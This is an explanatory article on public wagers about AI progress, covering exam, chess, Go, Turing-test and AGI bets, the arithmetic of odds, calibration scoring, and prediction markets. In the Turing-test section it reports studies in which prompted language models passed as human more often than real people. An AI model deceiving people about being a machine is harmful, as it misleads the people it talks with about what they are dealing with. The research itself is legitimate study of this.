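# Public bets on AI milestones between skeptics and proponents

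## What is a public bet on AI, and what can it show?

A public bet on artificial intelligence is a wager, made publicly, on whether an AI system will do a specific thing by a specific date. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance have made such bets since 1968, when the subject was chess. Later bets concern the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation), university exams, research mathematics and the growth of the world economy. The stakes are often only a few hundred dollars. The terms are usually more interesting than the money, because two people who had been arguing in generalities had to agree in writing on what would prove one of them wrong.

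### The parts of a bet

Around the start of 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tried ChatGPT on his latest labor economics midterm and gave it a D. He did not expect great things from AI. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise too much and deliver too little, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research institute Epoch AI, disagreed, and the two agreed on a bet.

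Barnett bets that by January 30, 2029, an AI of his choosing will earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each and an A-minus counting as an A. The stakes are $500 a side, and Barnett paid his in advance. Caplan grades the exams as he would a student's, and the grades determine the resolution, the decision on who has won. Because this gives Caplan a good deal of power over the result, Barnett may appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both accept, who can throw out an exam and substitute an older one. If the appeals judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or cannot comply, Caplan's side keeps the $500.

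Researchers use the term operationalization for turning a claim such as "AI is overrated" into a condition that someone can check. The condition usually leaves out part of the original claim. One reader of Caplan's post objected that passing exams has no economic use except to students who want to cheat, and would have preferred a bet on marketing copy or film scripts. The objection is fair up to a point, because Caplan doubted that AI would amount to much, and an A in labor economics is at best partial evidence on that question.

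Barnett took the faster side in this bet, which wins if the milestone arrives by the deadline, and Caplan took the slower side. The same person can take different sides in different bets. In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had taken the slower side against people who thought that dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people across most mental work.) That bet was still open when Barnett paid Caplan, so for a while he had bets on both sides. Besiroglu later took the faster side too. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt recalls giving him 3:1 odds in March 2025 against AI matching the year's best mathematics papers by 2030.

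Whether someone is a skeptic or a proponent depends on the milestone, the date and the opponent, so the same person can be both without contradicting himself. Barnett, for example, later explained that his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams was about 2025, while his median for one that radically transforms the human condition was 2047. He would sound like an enthusiast to Caplan but a skeptic to someone who expects such a transformation by 2029.

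### What the odds imply

Caplan and Barnett bet at even odds. Unequal stakes carry more information. Suppose Ana stakes $30 against Ben's $90 that a robot will win a national baking contest by 2030. If she gives the robot a probability *p*, she expects to gain 90*p* and to lose 30(1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* = 30/120, or 25%. In general, someone who risks *a* to win *b* has an expected gain of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is zero at

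*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the break-even probability. Ben risks $90 to win $30, so he needs at least a 75% chance that the robot fails, which means at most a 25% chance that it succeeds. If both of them expect to profit, Ana must believe the chance of success is above 25% and Ben must believe it is below. We can't tell from the odds how far above or below their estimates are, so Ana's could be 26% or 95%.

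A bet with unequal stakes isn't always a prediction of the outcome, though people often read it as one. In one of the 2022 bets, Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against an opponent's $1,500 that AI progress would be slow up to 2030. They needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, so losing would be only weak evidence of poor judgement. When he announced the bet, Barnett wrote that he thought he would more likely than not lose it, but took it because the expected gain was still positive.

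### Calibration and two ways to score it

A forecaster's judgement can be assessed by comparing the probabilities they gave across many forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. If they give ten events an 80% chance and only five happen, they were overconfident.

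Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster can do it by giving the long-run average as the probability of every event. The Brier score and the log score also reward sharper forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

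| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If eight of the ten forecasts at 80% come true, the average Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and the average log score is −0.50. If only five come true, the scores are 0.34 and −0.92, both worse than the 0.25 and −0.69 that anyone gets by saying 50% every time. The two scores differ mainly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who calls something certain and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which other forecasts can offset in the average, but a log score of minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity however good the other forecasts are.

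Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A bet doesn't have this property, because Ana would take the same bet whether she thought the probability was 26% or 95%. A published probability is therefore a better measure of what somebody believes.

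### The case for betting

Robin Hanson gave the fullest early answer in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He argued that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right, and that anonymous reviewers pass judgement at no risk to themselves. He cited a precedent from around 1651, when physicians whom the British medical schools had shut out challenged the establishment to a wager of 300 florins. Each side would treat half of a group of 200 or 500 poor patients, divided by lot, and they would count the funerals.

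Hanson's modern version was a market in scientific claims, where anyone who made a disputed claim would back it with at least a token sum. Alfred Wegener, for example, proposed a theory of continental drift that most geologists of his day called impossible. By offering to bet at odds of 1 to 4, he would in effect have claimed at least a 20% chance of vindication (1/5, by the same break-even calculation). Instead of ridiculing or ignoring him, his opponents would have had to accept that figure, along with what it implied about the value of his research, or bet enough money against him to push the odds down. Hanson answered the objection that betting suits only clear-cut questions, such as horse races, by arguing that every way of rewarding good work needs an arbiter, and that a subject too unclear to bet on is also hard to peer review.

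Some evidence has since supported the market version. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project that tried to replicate 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, and ran a prediction market beforehand. The prices distinguished very well between the studies that would replicate and those that would not. It is doubtful how much of this applies to bets on AI, because two people with a wager are, in Hanson's words, "a very thin market", without the many traders who correct one another in a larger one.

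During the 2012 US election campaign, the forecaster Nate Silver, whose models gave Barack Obama a high chance of reelection, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times* called the offer inappropriate. Tabarrok, the appeals judge in the exam bet, replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that she had given no argument and had merely treated betting as unseemly. He argued that betting acts as a tax because people who talk loosely will on average lose money if they have to bet on what they say. In a later Marginal Revolution post, *Bets and Beliefs*, he added that a tax also reduces the supply of the thing taxed, since people who know they may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

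Tabarrok went further in 2012 with a proposal that Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes. The newspaper should bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, pick the side at random, and tell him only after the election. Tabarrok thought Silver would then care about accuracy and not about who won. This does not quite work, because if a coin picks the side, the expected gain is zero however bad the odds are. Silver should expect to lose money on bad odds only if an opponent can choose which side to take.

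The main thing a bet adds to a published forecast is an opponent. Forecasters can choose their own wording and interpret it generously afterwards, but an opponent has good reason to look for loopholes beforehand. The two must also agree on terms before the result is known, and the loser pays money and, if the bet is public, suffers some embarrassment. A bet need not come with reasons, though. Several readers of the 2022 offer from Barnett and Besiroglu complained that it contained no argument for slower progress. Barnett answered that he had meant it only as a bet, and that requiring hours of written argument with each one would mean fewer bets.

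The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the norm itself, fearing that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan partly agreed, but argued that the tax falls only on people who think out loud and refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That seems right when a speaker can withdraw a claim without much embarrassment, which is not always possible in public disputes about AI.

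### Simon, Ehrlich and the five metals

Most later public bets resemble one about metal prices that the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made in 1980. Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected population and economic growth to use up the world's resources, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep making them cheaper. They agreed to use prices as a measure of scarcity. Ehrlich, with help from John Harte and John Holdren, picked an equal dollar amount each of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides bet on whether the total price, adjusted for inflation, would be higher or lower ten years later. By 1990 it had fallen a long way, and Simon won. Textbooks and newspaper columns have retold the story ever since, often as proof that scarcity is no great worry.

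In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) recalculated the bet for every possible starting year, using inflation-adjusted US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year windows, with an average return of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 twenty-five-year windows. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for him in the series. Their earlier draft, *Luck or Skill?* (2009), used prices up to 2007 and found that he would have won 61.2% of 98 ten-year windows.

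This weakens the popular moral of the story but does little to support Ehrlich's. The 99 windows overlap heavily, and only ten separate decades fit in the period. A six-to-four split in ten trials could easily be chance. The end date also matters, because the study includes the steep rise in commodity prices after 2000, and the window from 1998 to 2008 was Ehrlich's best. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which the paper cites, gave Simon five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, as well as the century as a whole. Metal prices move with business cycles, cartels and wars as well as with scarcity, so one basket over one decade could not settle the larger question.

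Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analyzed the bet between Simon and Ehrlich as a financial trade in *Better lucky than good*, with Simon in effect selling Ehrlich's metals short. In a passage that the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) quotes, they fault Simon for accepting so few metals. If he believed that resources in general would get cheaper, he should have asked for as large a basket as possible, so that bad luck with a few metals could not lose him the bet. The same reasoning favors AI bets on a list of milestones over bets on one, although the advantage is smaller if a single technical advance can lead to several milestones at once.

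Fifteen years after their first bet, Simon and Ehrlich could no longer agree on what to measure, and they never made a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, and Simon turned them all down. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, his critics said he lacked courage, while Simon said the new measures had little to do with human well-being.

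### Long Bets

Most bets on AI are private arrangements that the bettors announce on a blog or social media. The main attempt to give such bets a permanent home is Long Bets, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit for long-term thinking, runs it. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly calls it an accountability mechanism that keeps a public list of predictions to make people take responsibility for them. Business Insider traces the idea to a 1995 bet about the state of the world in 2020.

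Anyone can publish a prediction there, with an argument for it, for a $50 fee. If someone challenges the prediction, each side stakes the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years. The winner's chosen charity gets the stakes plus half of any earnings on them, and the foundation keeps the other half. The most famous entry is Warren Buffett's million-dollar bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds over ten years, which he won.

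In 2017, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen reviewed the registry in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Gwern counted 29 bets in fifteen years, nine of them finished, and attributed much of the inactivity to the rules. Bets must be at even odds, which excludes many disagreements. If one person thinks an event is 60% likely and another thinks it is certain, both want the same side. The rules also lock up the stakes, which could earn more elsewhere. Suppose that a donor could earn 7% a year in the stock market and that the registry's fund earns 3%. A stake that doubles with probability *p* after *t* years then has a higher expected return than the stock market only if 2*p* × 1.03^*t* is greater than 1.07^*t*. The donor needs to be 54% sure of winning a two-year bet and 73% sure of winning a ten-year bet, and beyond about 18 years even a certain win would return less than the stock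 market.

Gwern also checked the predictions whose dates had passed and found that more than three times as many were false as true. The predictors were clearly poorly calibrated, since anyone willing to bet on a prediction at even odds should think it at least 50% likely. But nobody had challenged most of these predictions, so we can learn little from them about the smaller number of people who found an opponent.

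Gwern's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) examines how confident a bettor must be for a Long Bet to raise more money for charity. In a comment on it, the programmer who wrote the original software for the Long Bets registry accepted the analysis but thought it missed the purpose, since nobody makes a Long Bet to raise more for charity. Buffett, he pointed out, was making a point in public. The registry's $20,000 bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 fits that description. The two sides entered it in 2002, and by Gwern's figures no degree of confidence could have made a 27-year bet raise more for charity.

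## How did the early bets on chess, Go and the Turing test go?

### Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, played a game at a party in Edinburgh against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research. After losing, McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. As Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*, Levy offered to bet him £500, then worth $1,250, that he was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, each took half of the bet.

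According to *The History of Computer Chess*, Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. He probably thought his chance of winning was much better than 50%, since he risked more than half a year's pay at even odds. Seymour Papert of MIT and Edward Kozdrowicki of the University of California later joined McCarthy's side, and the total rose to £1,250. For their side to win, a program had to beat Levy in a match, not just a single game, and the score would settle the bet without a judge.

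By 1973 Levy was even more confident. In a passage quoted in PaperBackSwap's biography of him, he wrote that he would clearly win in 1978, and would still win if the bet were extended by ten years. He saw little conceptual progress in the previous two decades. He guessed that no program would become an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

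The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy explaining that he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when a program called Chess 4.5 began to do well. He played three challenge matches of two games each before the final match. Each time, he won the first game and the programmers conceded the second, presumably because their program could no longer win the match.

The deciding match began on August 26, 1978, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, against Chess 4.7, which ran on a Control Data mainframe. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, Levy drew the first game, won the second and third, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a score of 3½ to 1½. In the game he lost, he had chosen the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening. If the bet had been on a single game, McCarthy's side would have had a strong claim to the money around the deadline.

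People kept asking Levy whether his opponents had paid, so he answered in a February 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter, reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. He wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki had not and had given no satisfactory reply to his telephone calls and letters. Caplan avoided this problem in the exam bet by having Barnett pay in advance.

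Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then offered a $5,000 prize, including $1,000 of his own money, to the first team whose program could beat him. Deep Thought won it in London on December 12 and 13, 1989, by four games to none. Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Peter Jansen, who operated the program, as saying that professional bookmakers' odds on the match strongly favored Levy. Levy said he had fully expected to lose.

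Levy had not played serious chess for more than ten years and blundered often, so the match is weaker evidence than the score suggests of how Deep Thought would have done against him in 1978. But he would probably have lost at his best too. The Spectator (1989) reported that Deep Thought had already beaten the grandmasters Larsen, Byrne and Miles, and that it examined a million positions a second. In a note on Levy, the University of Alberta says his bet stood for 21 years. The bet itself ended after ten, but no program won a match against him until the twenty-second year.

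Levy's 1973 forecast was therefore only partly right. He would still have won the bet with ten more years, though with only about a year to spare. He was wrong about the rest. Deep Thought was playing well above the level of an International Master before 1990, and in 1997 its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Levy seems to have mistakenly treated the lack of new ideas as a limit, when much of the later improvement came from faster search.

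### The rook endgame

Levy also made two smaller bets on a single chess ending, king, rook and pawn against king and rook. In 1974, at a computer chess tournament in San Diego, he told the programmers of CHAOS that they could not get a computer to play it correctly for both sides within a year, winning whenever a win was possible and drawing whenever the position was a draw. They bet him $100 that they could. At the next year's tournament they paid him and admitted they had found the task too hard even to start.

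In 1977 Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who co-wrote the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka, and the arbiter was Yuri Averbakh, a leading authority on endgames. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost. In his account of the two bets, he says he had been "rather greedy".

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at the San Diego tournament, heard Levy say that a computer would never master this ending. Thompson calculated that a computer could work out the right result for every possible position in advance and store the answers in a table. Levy objected that the ending required looking too many moves ahead. Thompson replied that the number of moves didn't matter, because the program would look up the answer instead of searching for it. He then spent about ten years building such tables. Levy was right about the programs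 of 1974, but his argument applied only to programs that searched ahead.

### Tromp's Go bet

Go players had a similar reason for confidence in the 1990s, because the methods that worked in chess did badly at Go. In 1997 Darren Cook, a programmer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, or shodan, the first advanced amateur rank. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher then ranked 1-kyu, one rank below, wondered whether the answers would be as optimistic if people had to bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no computer would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

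The offer was only a sentence or two long, so the two men had to work out most of the terms in 2010. According to Computer-go.info, they settled on seven games during the London Open tournament, from December 28 to 31. They first planned on 40 minutes per player plus 20 seconds a move, but Tromp did not want to play three fast games a day, so they agreed on 90 minutes plus overtime. The slower pace probably helped him, since people blunder more than programs do when short of time.

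The original terms allowed "any hardware you can bring to the playing site". No limit had seemed necessary in 1997. Cook took the phrase to mean what a serious computer enthusiast might have at home, so two networked machines would be borderline and a cluster of 20 too many. Tromp accepted a cluster and thought a $5,000 limit on the hardware's value was reasonable. They later compromised again, allowing Cook to use a remote computer over the internet in the last five games.

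Meanwhile Go programs had improved a great deal, but by 2006 progress had slowed, and faster processors were doing little for the best programs. That year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method later known as Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position, spends more of them on the moves that have done well so far, and chooses a move that leads to many wins. It plays better with more games, so faster computers became useful again. In 2008 one such program, MoGo, beat a professional on the full-size board with a nine-stone head start, though it needed an 800-node supercomputer.

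By 2010 the program Zen had reached 3-dan on KGS, a popular Go server, which suggested it could beat Tromp. Zen's author declined to take part, however, so Cook used Many Faces of Go, which was probably weaker. Tromp had also improved since making the offer in 1997 and had been a European 2-dan for several years. In a forum poll attached to *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 Go players expected Tromp to win and seven expected the computer to. Tromp won the match by winning the first four games.

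American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) explains that Tromp had clearly won his bet, but that the broader question of when computers would reach shodan still had no formal answer. In January 2012 he played a best-of-five match online against Zen, which connected from Japan under the name Zen19, and lost three games to one. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on the server as 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, though Computer-go.info puts it at 3-dan in 2009. By 2016 programs were beating some of the best players in the world.

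Levy and Tromp both bet on slower progress, won at the deadline, and later lost to a program. If programs eventually reach a milestone, anyone who wins a bet against it will be overtaken at some point, so the length of the delay matters more than the later loss. I think McCarthy was badly wrong about the date and Cook only slightly wrong. McCarthy allowed ten years for something that took 21. Cook allowed nearly fourteen years and was about a year late, and he might have done better in 2010 if Zen's author had agreed to play.

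### Kapor, Kurzweil and the Turing test

The Long Bets registry's first bet, on the Turing test, is still open. It is between Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

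Kapor's argument rests on the breadth of the Turing test. A judge can raise any subject within human experience, and the computer has to answer well enough to pass as a person. Kapor thought that people draw on their bodies, emotions and memories of living in the world whenever they talk, and that a judge would eventually detect a machine that lacked them.

Kurzweil argued from trends in his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that models of the brain followed soon after the data. He expected computers to have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and therefore to pass the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that neuroscientists and AI researchers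 were among those who objected to his forecasts.

Language models now come closest to passing the Turing test, and they learn from enormous amounts of text, not from brain scans. Kurzweil could therefore win by being right about the date, even though progress took a different route from the one he described. Kapor could also win if a machine failed for a reason unrelated to bodies or emotions.

### How the test works

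Alan Turing's 1950 paper left open how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules he and Kapor adopted to fill these gaps.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or nominate someone, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone who represents a middle position. The committee writes the detailed procedures, including measures against cheating and a way to break its own deadlocks. It also appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, and nobody taking part may have enhanced their intelligence with machines or genetic engineering.

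In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates, the computer and the three foils, by text message for two hours each. This makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. At least two of the three judges must label the computer human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

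If the judges give the computer ranks of 3, 2 and 3, its median rank is 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer has matched or beaten two of them and meets the second condition. If two judges had ranked it last, its median would be 1, and it would fail.

The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks, because even a computer that imitated a person perfectly could fail a trial through bad luck. The judges could then only rank the four candidates at random. At least two candidates always meet the condition, and ties sometimes let in a third or fourth, so the computer's chance would be at least one half. It need not be much higher than that, and each human foil would face the same odds.

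The number of trials the computer must pass is therefore important. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify whether passing one is enough. If the computer has a one-half chance of passing each trial and the trials are independent, it would pass at least one of three in seven sessions out of eight, but all three in only one out of eight. The committee may have to decide how many passes are required, and its decision could matter as much as the quality of the computer.

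The foundation, Kurzweil or any committee member can call a session before 2029, but Kurzweil and the committee members must find the money for any session they call. The foundation does not have to conduct more than two sessions before a final one in 2029. A failed session does not end the bet, so Kurzweil can make several attempts if he can pay for them. He wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if nobody holds a test.

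### The study by Jones and Bergen

Claims that a machine had passed the Turing test began well before language models became good at conversation. In 2014 the organizers of a contest said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil stood to gain $20,000 and a good deal of reputation by agreeing, but he tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

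The later evidence is much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then decide which it was. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for humans and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They relied more on style and social and emotional cues than on signs of intelligence.

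In 2025 the same two researchers ran a harder version, closer to Turing's original. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes, then chose which was the human. Participants who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. *Large language models pass the Turing test* reports that when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly more or less often than they chose the real person. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

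The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the work. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that models can match people's tone, directness, humor and fallibility if they get the right prompts. The experiment tested a model together with instructions on how to seem human, which the rules of the bet would permit because they allow any kind of software.

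| | Kapor–Kurzweil rules | Jones and Bergen's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both partners at once |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One machine and one person |
| Judges | Three, whom the committee appoints | Many ordinary participants |
| Decision | Human or machine for each candidate, and a ranking | Which of the two is human |
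| Passing | Two of three votes, and a median rank that matches or beats two people | Participants choose the machine at least as often as the person |

The study does not settle the bet, partly because the committee did not run it, but more importantly because its conversations lasted five minutes rather than two hours. In five minutes a participant can ask only a few questions, and a machine may get through them with a casual tone and a few mistakes. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions in an invented life story, teach the candidate something new and see what it does with it, or test whether it knows too much to be human. The 73% figure does not show how quickly GPT-4.5's advantage would shrink in longer conversations, or whether it would disappear.

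The study still counts against Kapor's position. He expected machines to struggle to imitate a person, and one has now done so more convincingly than real people in a short conversation. Participants could tell ELIZA and an unprompted GPT-4o from people in the same five minutes, so the test was hard enough for some programs to fail. It remains unclear whether a model can keep up the imitation for two hours against judges who know what to look for.

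### Will anyone hold the test?

There seems to be no public record of a test being held or scheduled under the bet's rules. One commenter on *AGI When?*, from the prediction market Manifold, read the rules as committing Long Bets to hold a test no later than 2029. They also thought that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Companies want their models to be honest about being machines, but the results for GPT-4.5 suggest that a prompt can do much to make a model pass as human. One of the two men could also concede without a test.

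Forecasters disagree about the outcome. Metaculus, which combines people's probability estimates, hosts Barnett's (2020) question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. On October 30, 2025, its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. In November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two closely related questions at 52% and 55%.

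One explanation for the gap is the chance that no qualifying test takes place. The Manifold question at 60% resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. Leaving concessions aside, his chance of winning is

P(he wins) = P(a session takes place) × P(a computer passes, if it does).

If the second probability is 85%, a total of 60% implies about a 71% chance of a session, and a total of 52% implies about 61%. Those chances look low for a test that is scheduled for 2029 under the rules, so this explanation can probably account for only part of the gap. It also holds only if Metaculus forecasters were predicting what AI will be able to do and largely ignored whether anyone will organize the test.

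The 85% may be too high. Another Metaculus question is about when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, and its median answer in the same copy from October 2025 was May 10, 2029. This implies only a little more than a 50% chance before 2030, close to Manifold's figures. The tests are not identical and only 175 people had answered the second question, but it is hard to see why the Kapor–Kurzweil version should be so much easier. Some of the 525 forecasters may also have left old estimates in place.

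Errors in Manifold's prices can last, because traders must tie up their play money until 2029 to profit from correcting them, unless the price moves earlier. But its much larger market on when an AI will pass a high-quality Turing test implied a similar probability. In a copy of that market's page from March 2026, a commenter had added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%. The commenter also wondered whether the committee would accept three judges' votes or want more data.

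## What did Marcus and Brundage bet on, and where do the ten tasks stand?

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks, from following the plot of a film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected progress to stay fast.

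Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in their joint post, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage is betting that AI systems will be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can do seven or fewer, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

The bet is not about what either man wants. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default but would like society to be able to slow it down, and Marcus worries about rapid progress that outpaces work on giving AI human values.

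### The ten tasks

The tasks come from two of Marcus's earlier essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. Some go back to a challenge to Elon Musk in Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus and Brundage dropped the physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

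Marcus and Brundage say that an ordinary adult could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They did not label individual tasks, so the table assigns the levels by the order of their list.

| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives | Ordinary adult |
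| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about them that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, without obvious hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
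| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability |
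| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability |
| 10 | Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify | Limit of human ability |

Some of the levels are questionable. Few ordinary adults could write an obituary good enough for the *New York Times*, a standard the two men added as a clarification. Converting a proof into symbolic form is slow and specialized, but it requires much less originality than a Nobel-caliber discovery.

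The proof task also changed after Daniel Litt, the mathematician who bet against Besiroglu, raised concerns about it. A published proof may rely on earlier theorems that nobody has written in symbolic form, and those may rely on others, so converting ten pages could require converting hundreds first. Litt discussed the problem with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had framed the original challenge. The amended test uses only proofs whose theorems and definitions are in existing libraries of formal mathematics or within a limited number of extra pages of reading. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be decided later. The AI must correctly convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

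Marcus and Brundage call this a softening, and it does make each paper easier, but the pass mark is still very high. If an AI converts each paper correctly with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, it passes with probability *r*²⁰. An AI that succeeds on 90% of papers would pass only 12% of the time, and one that succeeds on 95% would pass 36% of the time. An AI would need to succeed on almost 97% of papers to have an even chance of passing.

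Both men agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, which is the G in AGI. Doing only seven would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. Several readers of the post pointed out that hardly anyone can write a prizewinning novel or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, and one told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI could do the first six tasks and convert any proof, but could not write or discover anything of prize quality, even though many people would call that system AGI.

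### What the odds imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so he breaks even at 2/22, or about 9%. If both expected to come out ahead, Brundage thought his chance of winning was above 91%, and Marcus thought Brundage's chance was below that.

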